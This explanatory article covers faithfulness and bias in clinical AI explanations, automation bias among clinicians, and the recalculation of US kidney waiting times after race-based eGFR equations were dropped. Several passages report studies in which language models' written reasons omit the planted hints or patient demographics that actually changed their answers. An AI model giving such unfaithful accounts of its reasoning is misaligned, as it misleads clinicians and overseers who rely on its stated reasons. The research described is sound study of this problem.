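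In one of their examples, a correct SHAP value was given a wrong medical explanation. The model gave a 97-year-old patient a 90% chance of admission, and a breathing rate of 16 breaths a minute had raised the score. The researchers describe this as an "elevated respiratory rate", but 16 is normal for an adult and was the median for admitted patients in the 2024 data. The SHAP value showed only that this number raised the model's score, and the researchers added the medical interpretation. Software that turns SHAP values into sentences, as TriageGO does, has to avoid the same mistake automatically for every patient.

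The scores were also too high at first. When the model gave a 50% chance of admission, the actual chance was about one in three. The researchers corrected this with a simple formula that left the order of the patients unchanged. Before the correction, the SHAP values would still have added up to the model's score, even though that score was too high.

### Reasons written by a language model

TriageGO's sentences come from the calculation behind its predictions. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instead writes both the triage level and the reason for it by continuing a passage word by word, as it was trained to do on huge amounts of text. If it writes the level first, it then writes a reason to fit that level. It can also write out its reasoning before the level, which researchers call a chain of thought, but the level may still depend on a detail in the notes that the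 reasoning leaves out.

A written reason is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, and plausible if it sounds right. A doctor can tell whether a reason is medically sound, but she can't tell by reading it whether it is faithful. Nurses can also give reasons that aren't the real ones, but a hospital can run a model again on the same patient with one thing changed, which it can't do with a nurse.

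Most research on language models in triage uses stored records or written cases, so the results don't affect any patient's place in the queue. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) reports an early test at the University of California, San Francisco, on the records of 251,000 adult visits. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models coped better than conventional machine learning with missing data and with patients unlike those in the training data. Lee, Shang and colleagues call this promising because language models can also explain their answers, but they also found biases related to combinations of sex and race.

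Someone at home may ask a consumer chatbot whether chest pain is urgent, and the answer may decide whether they go to hospital at all. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five doctors and ten laypeople to rate three chatbots' answers to 30 medical questions from a public forum. The doctors saw clear differences in the answers' accuracy and in the quality of their advice on urgency. The laypeople rated all three chatbots about equally well. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people at home can't easily recognise a bad answer.

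### Taking the reasons away

Researchers can test a model's written reason by deleting the fact it mentions and seeing whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues did this with 100 multiple-choice questions of the kind used in American medical licensing exams. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all of which now have successors. Each model had to answer in up to five steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out those words, one step at a time, and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

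The other 90% of the reasons may still have been true. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, a racing pulse and new confusion, and any two of these would justify level 2. Deleting them one at a time would never change the level, even though all three reasons are real. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their test gives only a lower limit on the share of true reasons, because it can't detect reasons that work together.

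They also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, and take this as a sign that the reasons were unfaithful. The figures don't really support this, because they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and there were far more right answers to begin with. ChatGPT got 92 questions right and eight wrong. If the deletions had corrected a third of its wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones, it would have gained fewer than three correct answers and lost almost five. In the experiment, the accuracy of all three models fell slightly.

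Their other main test gives stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what had changed the models' answers. They added a hint to each question, a sentence saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. An emergency department's notes can contain similar hints, such as a remark from the ambulance crew that the patient is "probably just anxious".

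*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) also deletes the medical facts that a model cites, and warns that a model can answer correctly while citing facts that had no effect on its answer. So a model's good record at assigning levels doesn't prove that the reasons it gives are the ones behind its answers. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for more direct evidence. They find the concepts inside a general language model that both its reasoning and its direct answer use, then switch those concepts off and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. A hospital could do this only with specialists and a model whose inner workings it can access.

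Most of these tests still differ greatly from real triage. Exam questions are tidy and have a single right answer, while triage notes are often incomplete and two good nurses may disagree about the level. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that medicine lacks a test of faithfulness for free text that follows patients over time.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's written explanations help people predict what it will do in other cases. But in one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated people's incomes, and its answer changed when the researchers changed a person's race or marital status. Its explanation mentioned neither. Explanations can therefore be useful on average and still omit what a patient would most want to know.

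A nurse who doubts a low level may want to know what would have to be different for the patient to get a higher one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats the ability to answer this as separate from the ability to explain the level given. A model may correctly name the facts behind a level 4 but be wrong about which new symptom would justify level 2, or the reverse.

### Changing one detail about the patient

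Researchers can also keep the medical facts the same and change something that shouldn't matter. Omar and colleagues did this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

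The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. Much of this bias raised the urgency of patients' cases, which can make other patients wait longer. A needless psychiatric assessment can also distract staff from a physical illness. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that changing the instructions reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases but didn't remove it.

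*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) used 32 pairs of positive and negative details about patients and also found discrimination. The most detailed test of this kind, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 352 children and models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Each model first assigned one of the five levels from the medical facts alone. The researchers then added one line, for example about the family's housing, and asked again. The instructions told the models to ignore such information.

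The models often changed a child's triage level when the researchers added a line about race or language, which should have made no difference. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, did so in 53% of cases. MedGemma-27B-IT, a model designed for medicine, did so in 40% of cases and usually rated the child as less urgent. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller general model, did so in 19% of cases, but this fell to about 5% after Aljohani and colleagues retrained it on triage cases.

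These percentages alone don't measure bias, because almost any added line can change a model's output. Adding a line saying that the child spoke English changed the triage level the small model assigned in 19% of cases, although most American nurses would assume this anyway. Comparing the effects of two opposite lines is more informative. The table shows the share of cases in which each line lowered or raised the child's assigned urgency.

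| Added line | Original model: less urgent | Original model: more urgent | Retrained model: less urgent | Retrained model: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Homeless or at risk of it | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The two lines about housing changed the original model's triage level about equally often, but in opposite directions. If a hospital's form always recorded housing, a child with a stable home could rank below a homeless child with the same symptoms. The retrained model shows much less of this pattern.

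A line about a busy night or weekend made the retrained model rank children as less urgent in 10.5% of cases, which concerns Aljohani and colleagues. But a line about a quiet department did so in 9.9%, so the rush itself may have had little effect.

Because a model that gave every child level 3 would pass all these tests, the researchers also added facts that should matter. The retrained model raised the urgency in every case when they wrote that the child was having a seizure, and in 90% of cases when they added severe pain. But the researchers let the models answer only with a level, so the test can't show whether the models would have mentioned the housing or the language in a written reason.

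A nurse who suspects that a patient's homelessness affected his level could try a simple version of this test by deleting the mention of it from the notes and running the model again. She would have to repeat the test several times, because some models give different answers to the same text. Aljohani and colleagues had to exclude one model that gave the same level in all five runs for only 4% of the children. Suppose a model gives a patient level 3 in 70% of runs and level 2 in the other 30%. Two runs on identical notes would then disagree 42% of the time, so a single change of level after the deletion would be very weak evidence that homelessness affected the result.

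## An experiment on whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model

A nurse in a busy department can't run a model ten times to find out what changed a patient's level. Software makers usually show her an explanation beside each prediction instead, hoping she will notice when the reasons are bad. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians do notice. Their team included Jenna Wiens, who also worked on the audit of Epic's first sepsis model.

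### Heat maps and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each case in the survey described a patient with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could no longer work properly, and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

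Each clinician first judged two patients without help, then six more with a model's rating for each disease. A reasonably accurate model produced the ratings for three of those six patients, and a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased produced the ratings for the other three. One such biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

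The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone. The explanation was a heat map, a coloured layer over the X-ray that marked the areas that influenced the model's rating. For patients over 80, it could highlight low-density bones, which are common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia, so a careful reader had a clue that something was wrong.

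The Hospitalist defines accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. The first row of the table shows accuracy without a model, and the other rows show how it changed.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
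| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The interval for the 73.0% figure is 68.3% to 77.8%. Each clinician made nine judgements with a biased model, three for each of three patients, so a drop of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The heat maps prevented about one mistake for every five clinicians.

That improvement of 2.3 points could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. At the upper end, heat maps would undo more than half of the harm, and at the lower end they would add to it. Heat maps did not prevent the harm, but the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which favours verifying models over explaining them, cites the 9.1-point drop as part of its case, although clinicians who saw no explanation did slightly worse.

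Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees a coloured patch has to recognise that it covers bone and guess that the model is using bone as a sign of age. The doctor then has to decide how much to trust a rating that may still be correct, because many 80-year-olds have pneumonia.

The clinicians worked through written cases in an online survey, so they couldn't examine anyone, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Of the cases that included a model's ratings, half used a biased model, a larger share than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. The experiment tested only heat maps, while ranking software more often lists factors such as age and blood results. The clinicians were also diagnosing patients rather than disputing their place in a queue.

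### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) traces the idea to research on aviation and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

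*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. A doctor with 20 patients has good reason to give less attention to whatever a usually reliable machine has already checked.

Automation bias can also make clinicians do too little. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. Giving needless antibiotics because a model suggests pneumonia is an error of commission. A wrongly low rank can lead to an error of omission, which is harder to notice because nothing happens.

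Some of the Michigan researchers later found that clinicians may miss treatments even when they are told that a model is withholding its prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat similar patients. For the predictions most likely to mislead, the researchers compared three conditions: no model, the prediction shown, and a message that the model "defers to you".

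| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than usual. Everyone in this group had first confirmed that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. The researchers suggest that some clinicians took it as a sign that the patient did not have the disease anyway. If so, staff may also be reassured when no alarm sounds for a patient, even when the software has silenced one.

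### More right answers without more errors caught

An explanation can raise a doctor's accuracy without helping her spot the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice that is right for 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. With explanations, she trusts the model more and accepts 90% of each.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
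|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 |

Her accuracy rises by 12 points because the model is usually right, but she now catches two of its errors instead of six. If the model got worse, for example after a change in the patients or the software, she would be less likely to notice than before.

This may partly explain the clearest benefit in a recent trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three saw output from GPT-4, an older language model. One of these saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.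 Radiologists who saw the reasoning were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) more often than those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation.

The reasoning mainly seems to have made radiologists readier to accept correct diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 63% to 80% of the time when they saw the list of five, about 30% when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw only a bare answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. It may have helped compared with the list, but these rates don't show that it helped compared with a bare answer.

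GPT-4 also got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it didn't, so the two groups received advice of different quality. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model's help made the most difference.

Citations can persuade doctors in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians working in dermatology a language model that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

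Physicians sometimes gave up a right answer when the model was wrong. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer tempting may have judged its sources more favorably, so the citations may not have caused the change of mind.

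Other trials have found that explanations have little effect, or can't separate their effect from that of the model's prediction. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's prediction explained by SHAP values. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but the prediction alone might have raised it as much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study that measured the two effects separately. Its 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model and 88.5% with an added explanation, but the last increase could be due to chance. The review rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

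Since December 2022, a hospital in China has used a model that recommends insulin doses and gives explanations with them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that when eight clinicians tried the system on the records of 40 patients, their decisions improved slightly, but not significantly. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) mentions a more positive result by Prinster and colleagues. Radiologists who saw which features of a scan had influenced the model's advice were more accurate than those who saw typical examples. The first group was also more receptive to the advice, so part of the gain may again have come from greater acceptance.

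Training doesn't seem to remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Those given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

These results make more sense if clinicians tend to judge whether a reason sounds plausible, which takes seconds, rather than whether the advice is correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. An explanation should therefore help most when it points to something a clinician can quickly check. If the explanation in the invented ward read "lactate 1, taken nine hours ago" instead of "low lactate", the doctor would see that the result was old and have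 a reason to order a new test.

### What a survey of nurses can measure

Hospitals often judge explanations by asking staff whether they like them. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine hospitals in Shanghai who had all used the same triage software for at least three months. The software recommends one of four triage levels, and the nurse makes the final decision.

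The nurses rated statements on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the software gave clear reasons tended to have a better opinion of it, and those with a better opinion were more likely to want to keep using it. In the statistical model, a rating of the reasons one standard deviation higher went with an opinion 0.385 standard deviations more favourable. An opinion one standard deviation more favourable went with an intention to use the software that was 0.629 higher. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.24, a modest link between clear reasons and wanting to use the software.

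Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the survey didn't measure whether the software was accurate, how often nurses overruled it or what happened to the patients. Software that gave clear but false reasons for wrong levels could have produced the same survey answers. The survey also can't show that clear reasons improved nurses' opinions of the software, since nurses who already liked it may have rated everything about it more highly.

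In experiments that measured both opinions and behaviour, people's opinions of the explanations did not match the effects on their behaviour. The radiologists in the GPT-4 trial rated the three formats as about equally helpful, although their accuracy varied with the format. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study of planning shifts, users welcomed the explanations, but the explanations did not change how much advice they accepted. Eye tracking showed that users looked longer at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which they needed to check.

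In the Shanghai survey, nurses who felt able to question or overrule the software without being blamed also had a better opinion of it. This link was about as strong as the one between clear reasons and a better opinion. It may matter more for a patient with a doubtful rank, because a nurse who sees that the rank is wrong but fears blame for changing it may leave it alone.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

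Some researchers, including the philosopher Alex John London in 2019, have argued that hospitals should stop relying on explanations and demand better evidence that models work. London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. He thinks medicine should likewise judge models by their tested accuracy, especially since plausible medical theories have often turned out to be wrong.

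In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that the methods then available for explaining single predictions offered false hope. They recommended thorough validation, which means testing a model's accuracy on patients it was not trained on, including patients at other hospitals. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a factor in an explanation for a cause of the patient's illness.

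The Michigan experiment supports them. An auditor could have exposed any of its biased models without a heat map. For example, the auditor could have compared predicted and actual pneumonia in patients over 80 and found the fault in an afternoon, before any clinician saw a rating. Relying on hundreds of busy clinicians to find the same fault one X-ray at a time is a much weaker safeguard.

But validation can miss faults that an explanation reveals. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk would have passed a test at the hospitals that supplied its data. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of intensive care deaths in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Such a model could score well in a test and then fail when visiting habits changed. In both examples, though, people found the fault by studying the whole model, which is a job for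 developers and auditors rather than a doctor with a few minutes.

The comparison with aspirin also fits a low rank badly, because a doctor gets no quick feedback on whether the rank was right. After prescribing a painkiller, a doctor can ask the patient an hour later whether it worked and try another if it didn't.

### Disputing one patient's rank

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients need to be able to contest a diagnosis made with AI. To do so, they said, patients need information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the system and staff divided the work. A doctor who disputes a rank on a patient's behalf needs much the same information, and average performance over thousands of patients doesn't show whether the system ranked that patient correctly.

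Patient B in the invented ward ranked last, with a score of 0.04, because the model used a nine-hour-old lactate result. Good validation would give his doctor a useful starting point. Suppose an audit shows that about 4% of patients with his score deteriorate. His doctor finds that he is newly confused. Among patients with that score, new confusion is five times as common in those who deteriorate as in those who don't. His odds of deteriorating therefore rise from 0.04/0.96, or 0.042, to 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. That equals the score of patient C, who holds the second of the two places, so B's doctor has an argument for giving him a place.

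She could make this argument only because she knew the model used just age and lactate. If the model had already counted confusion, she would have counted it twice. So even a doctor who accepts the audit completely needs to know what data went into her patient's score.

The audit also can't show her that B's lactate was out of date. It could show that the model is less accurate for patients with old blood results, but she would still have to find out that B was one of them. She could then send a new sample and get his rank corrected without understanding how the model weighs its inputs or seeing a SHAP value.

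The rank would be much harder to contest if the fault lay in what the algorithm was designed to predict. The woman whose care-management score predicted her medical costs might have had an accurate record, leaving her doctor nothing in it to correct.

Letting doctors dispute ranks also puts other patients at risk. If B moves up, C loses a place, perhaps because C's doctor was busy or less forceful. Doctors' instincts are also not always better than the software. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those it was helping. A hospital could reduce this risk by changing a rank only for a reason that someone else can check, such as a newer blood result or a sign the model never received. The doctor's doubt would then be enough to get B a new blood test, and the result would decide whether he moved up.

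## Kidney waiting times recalculated from old blood tests

A fresh blood sample could correct patient B's rank the same night. Thousands of Black patients on the American kidney waiting list ranked too low because laboratories had for years used equations that made their kidneys look healthier than they were. Since 2023, hospitals have been using old blood tests to work out when each patient's wait should have begun.

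### When the clock starts

In the United States, patients who need a kidney gain priority the longer they have waited. The wait averages three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). An adult's clock can start with dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, or when kidney function falls to 20 or below. This number is roughly how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter per minute. Doctors can't easily measure it, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with the patient's age and sex. A patient who already has a low enough estimate when she registers with a transplant hospital starts her clock on the day she registers, as Li (2024) explains in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*. (The "eGFR" in such titles is the estimate.)

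From 1999, the standard equations also raised the estimate of kidney function for Black patients. Creatinine comes largely from muscle, and the developers of the first equation assumed that Black people have more muscle on average, which would make a high level a weaker sign of kidney disease. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues call this assumption a misconception in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026). They report that the first equation added 21% to the estimate, its successor 16%, and a version with a second blood marker 8%.

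Suppose a Black woman's creatinine, age and sex give an estimate of 18. Under the 2009 equation, the laboratory multiplies this by about 1.16 and reports 20.9, so her waiting time doesn't start. A white woman of the same age with the same blood result can start hers the day she registers. The Black woman can't start hers until her unmultiplied estimate falls to about 17.2.

How long that takes depends on how fast her kidneys are failing. Getting from 20 to 17.2 takes about eight months if her estimate drops by four points a year, but almost three years if it drops by one point a year. The equation therefore caused the longest delays for patients whose disease progressed slowly.

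### The ban and the repair

In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended estimating kidney function without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. The ban applied only to new calculations, so patients already on the list kept their late starting dates.

OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* sets out the repair, which the network's board approved in December 2022. It took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave every kidney transplant programme until 3 January 2024 to complete four steps:

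1. Tell all its kidney candidates, whatever their race, about the review.
2. Look for old test results for each Black candidate.
3. Send the network a form for each affected candidate, with the proof and the signature of the candidate's physician or surgeon.
4. Tell all candidates whether they qualified, and send the network a signed statement that the work was complete.

Hospitals had to show that a candidate once had an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or lower without the race term. OPTN's *For professionals*, a guide for hospitals, describes two ways to do this. Some laboratories had printed two estimates on their reports, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and a report with both was enough. Otherwise, the hospital could send a dated laboratory report with the race-based estimate, along with its own recalculation without the race term. The network then moved the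 start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of the test.

The first notice let patients look for records that their hospital didn't have. Because it went to everyone, it could also alert a Black patient whose race the hospital had recorded wrongly. The review covered patients whose waiting time had started with dialysis, since the equation might have kept their estimated kidney function above 20 before that. Hospitals that had never used a race-based equation also had to take part. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Transplant Quality Corner* (2023) points out that their patients might have race-based results from before they were referred.

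Good Morning America reported the case of a patient named Evans, whose starting date moved from April 2019 to 2015. Hospitals must still check each new candidate after the deadline, and patients can supply old results at any time.

### How many patients gained time

The network published its first-year count in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024). The later figures come from a national study by Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. Lapid, reporting for Reuters, gives the study's exact patient count, and The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the other two figures.

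| | By 3 January 2024 | By June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who gained time | 13,528 | 21,119 |
| Median gain | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Of these, received a transplant | 2,867 | 7,484 |

In the first year, a quarter of the gains were 0.9 years or less, another quarter were 2.9 years or more, and the largest was 21 years. The median is close to the 1.9-year delay that earlier modelling predicted, according to Obayemi and colleagues.

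Some of the 7,484 would have received a kidney without the extra time, so comparing transplant rates is more informative. Khazanchi and colleagues found that the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings right after the policy began and then levelled off. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared the 14 months before and after the policy. Transplants from deceased donors became more frequent for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were already declining, with no apparent difference between the groups after the policy began.

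In Li's figures, Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2% in the two years after the 2022 ban. That period overlaps with the restoration of waiting time, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two policies.

Moving some patients up the list moves others down. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in the transplant rate for other patients, but this is weaker evidence that the policy didn't harm them than a commentary published with the study suggested. Black patients make up about 30% of the list. If every extra kidney they received would otherwise have gone to someone else, the rate for the remaining 70% would have fallen by only about 2.3 per 1,000 listings, a drop that would be easy to miss. The total number of transplants was also growing, which would have hidden a small loss.

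### Patients without the right records

Fewer than one in three Black candidates gained any waiting time. Schold's analysis, described by CU Anschutz, found a similar share in the first year, 32% of Black candidates' listings. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some patients may have had no earlier test because they didn't learn of their kidney disease until their kidneys failed. He also suspected that some hospitals had more resources to search for old results, which might be held by a health system in another part of the country.

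Obayemi and colleagues followed all 274 Black candidates whom the network identified at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result in the hospital's records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Some of the 104 patients in the second row may have lost no waiting time, because they never had an estimate that the race term pushed above 20. Others may have lost time but couldn't prove it, because the estimate came from a family doctor's surgery or an independent laboratory whose results never reached the hospital. The hospital's records don't show which patients are in which group. Patients who gained nothing were more likely to have blood results only from after they had started dialysis, which is too late to show when their waiting time should have begun.

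In some places the evidence no longer exists. Obayemi and colleagues cite reports that clinics and health systems erased old race-based estimates. This removed proof that patients needed, though it may have seemed like part of correcting the bias. If the creatinine value survived, a hospital could recalculate the estimate, but it would still lack the laboratory report that the network's guide asks for.

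Other single hospitals restored time to between 26% and 54% of the candidates they reviewed. Their methods differed, and their patients may have too. Northwestern's staff searched its electronic records by hand, while some hospitals also contacted the patients' earlier doctors. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* also mentions that hospitals varied in how consistently they used the policy. Yet all 230 active programmes had signed the statement that they had finished the job, so nobody could tell from the signatures alone how thoroughly each had searched.

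The network later tightened the rules. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), effective 10 September 2025, requires each hospital to have a written plan listing the sources it will search and to record the result in the patient's file, even if it finds nothing. Poff (2025), in a briefing of the same title, explains that hospitals must also tell all candidates whether they qualify and report the network's decision on a request within 10 business days. The network considered a standard list of sources but decided that hospitals differed too much for one to work.

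The main objection was the workload. Hospitals had to send the new notices to everyone who had registered since 4 January 2024, and several committees of transplant professionals argued that this would take staff away from other work. The committee behind the change replied that patients' understanding of their waiting time mattered more than the extra work. It gave hospitals a year to send the notices and excused them from repeating any they could show they had already sent.

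### Is the new date the right one?

Some experts thought dropping race from the equations was an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others saw no scientific merit in a yes-or-no race term that ignored ancestry and social conditions. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that common estimates didn't match directly measured kidney function well. Removing the race term made patients reach the threshold of 20 sooner, but that doesn't prove their true kidney function crossed it on the new date. The case for correcting waiting times doesn't depend on such proof, because the correction gives Black patients the date on which they would have met the threshold if the laboratory had treated their blood results like everyone else's.

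The policy also restores waiting time only to Black patients, although any patient can be listed late because a doctor was slow to refer them. The network responds that the race term never raised other patients' kidney function estimates. The required proof is meant to separate delays caused by the equation from delays with other causes.

A white patient who has an estimated kidney function of 18 but registers a year later gets no credit for that year, while a Black patient whose estimate qualifies for correction gets credit from the date of the test, even if she registered much later. She gets this credit because the inflated estimate could have delayed her referral as well as the start of her waiting time. Nobody can show that a particular patient would have registered at once, though, so some people may have gained more time than they lost because of the equation. Others gained too little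 because their doctors rarely tested their blood.

### What a recalculation needs

Hospitals could redo these decisions because the equations were public and needed only a few inputs. The threshold was also fixed, so a hospital could recalculate one patient's starting date without anyone else's data.

The original blood result is more useful than the estimate because the hospital can use the creatinine value to calculate a race-neutral estimate directly. Suppose the only surviving record for a Black patient is an estimate of 24. If the laboratory used the 2009 equation, dividing by 1.16 gives 20.7, and she doesn't qualify. If it used the earlier equation, dividing by 1.21 gives 19.8, and she does. The network never recorded which equation produced an estimate.

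The network couldn't have found the affected patients from its own data. Li notes that the network stores only estimates of 20 or lower, and the equation had kept these patients above 20. Similarly, an early-warning system that stored data only for patients who set off an alarm would have no data on the patients it missed.

Finding the patients also required a record of their race. Lapid reports that the researchers criticised recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in a national kidney database, saying this would make such inequities harder to monitor. Race can be removed from an equation and still be kept in the records that can reveal the equation's effects.

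A model that developers retrain or update requires more records. Suppose a hospital retrains its deterioration model every three months. It discovers that last spring's version treated missing lactate results as normal, and wants to find every patient whom that version ranked too low.

| What the hospital kept | Score shown last spring | Score without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | Lost | Can be calculated with a repaired model |
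| Scores only | Known | Lost |
| Patient data and scores | Known | Can be calculated with a repaired model |
| Patient data, scores and the spring version | Known, and staff can reproduce it | Can be calculated by repairing only the fault |

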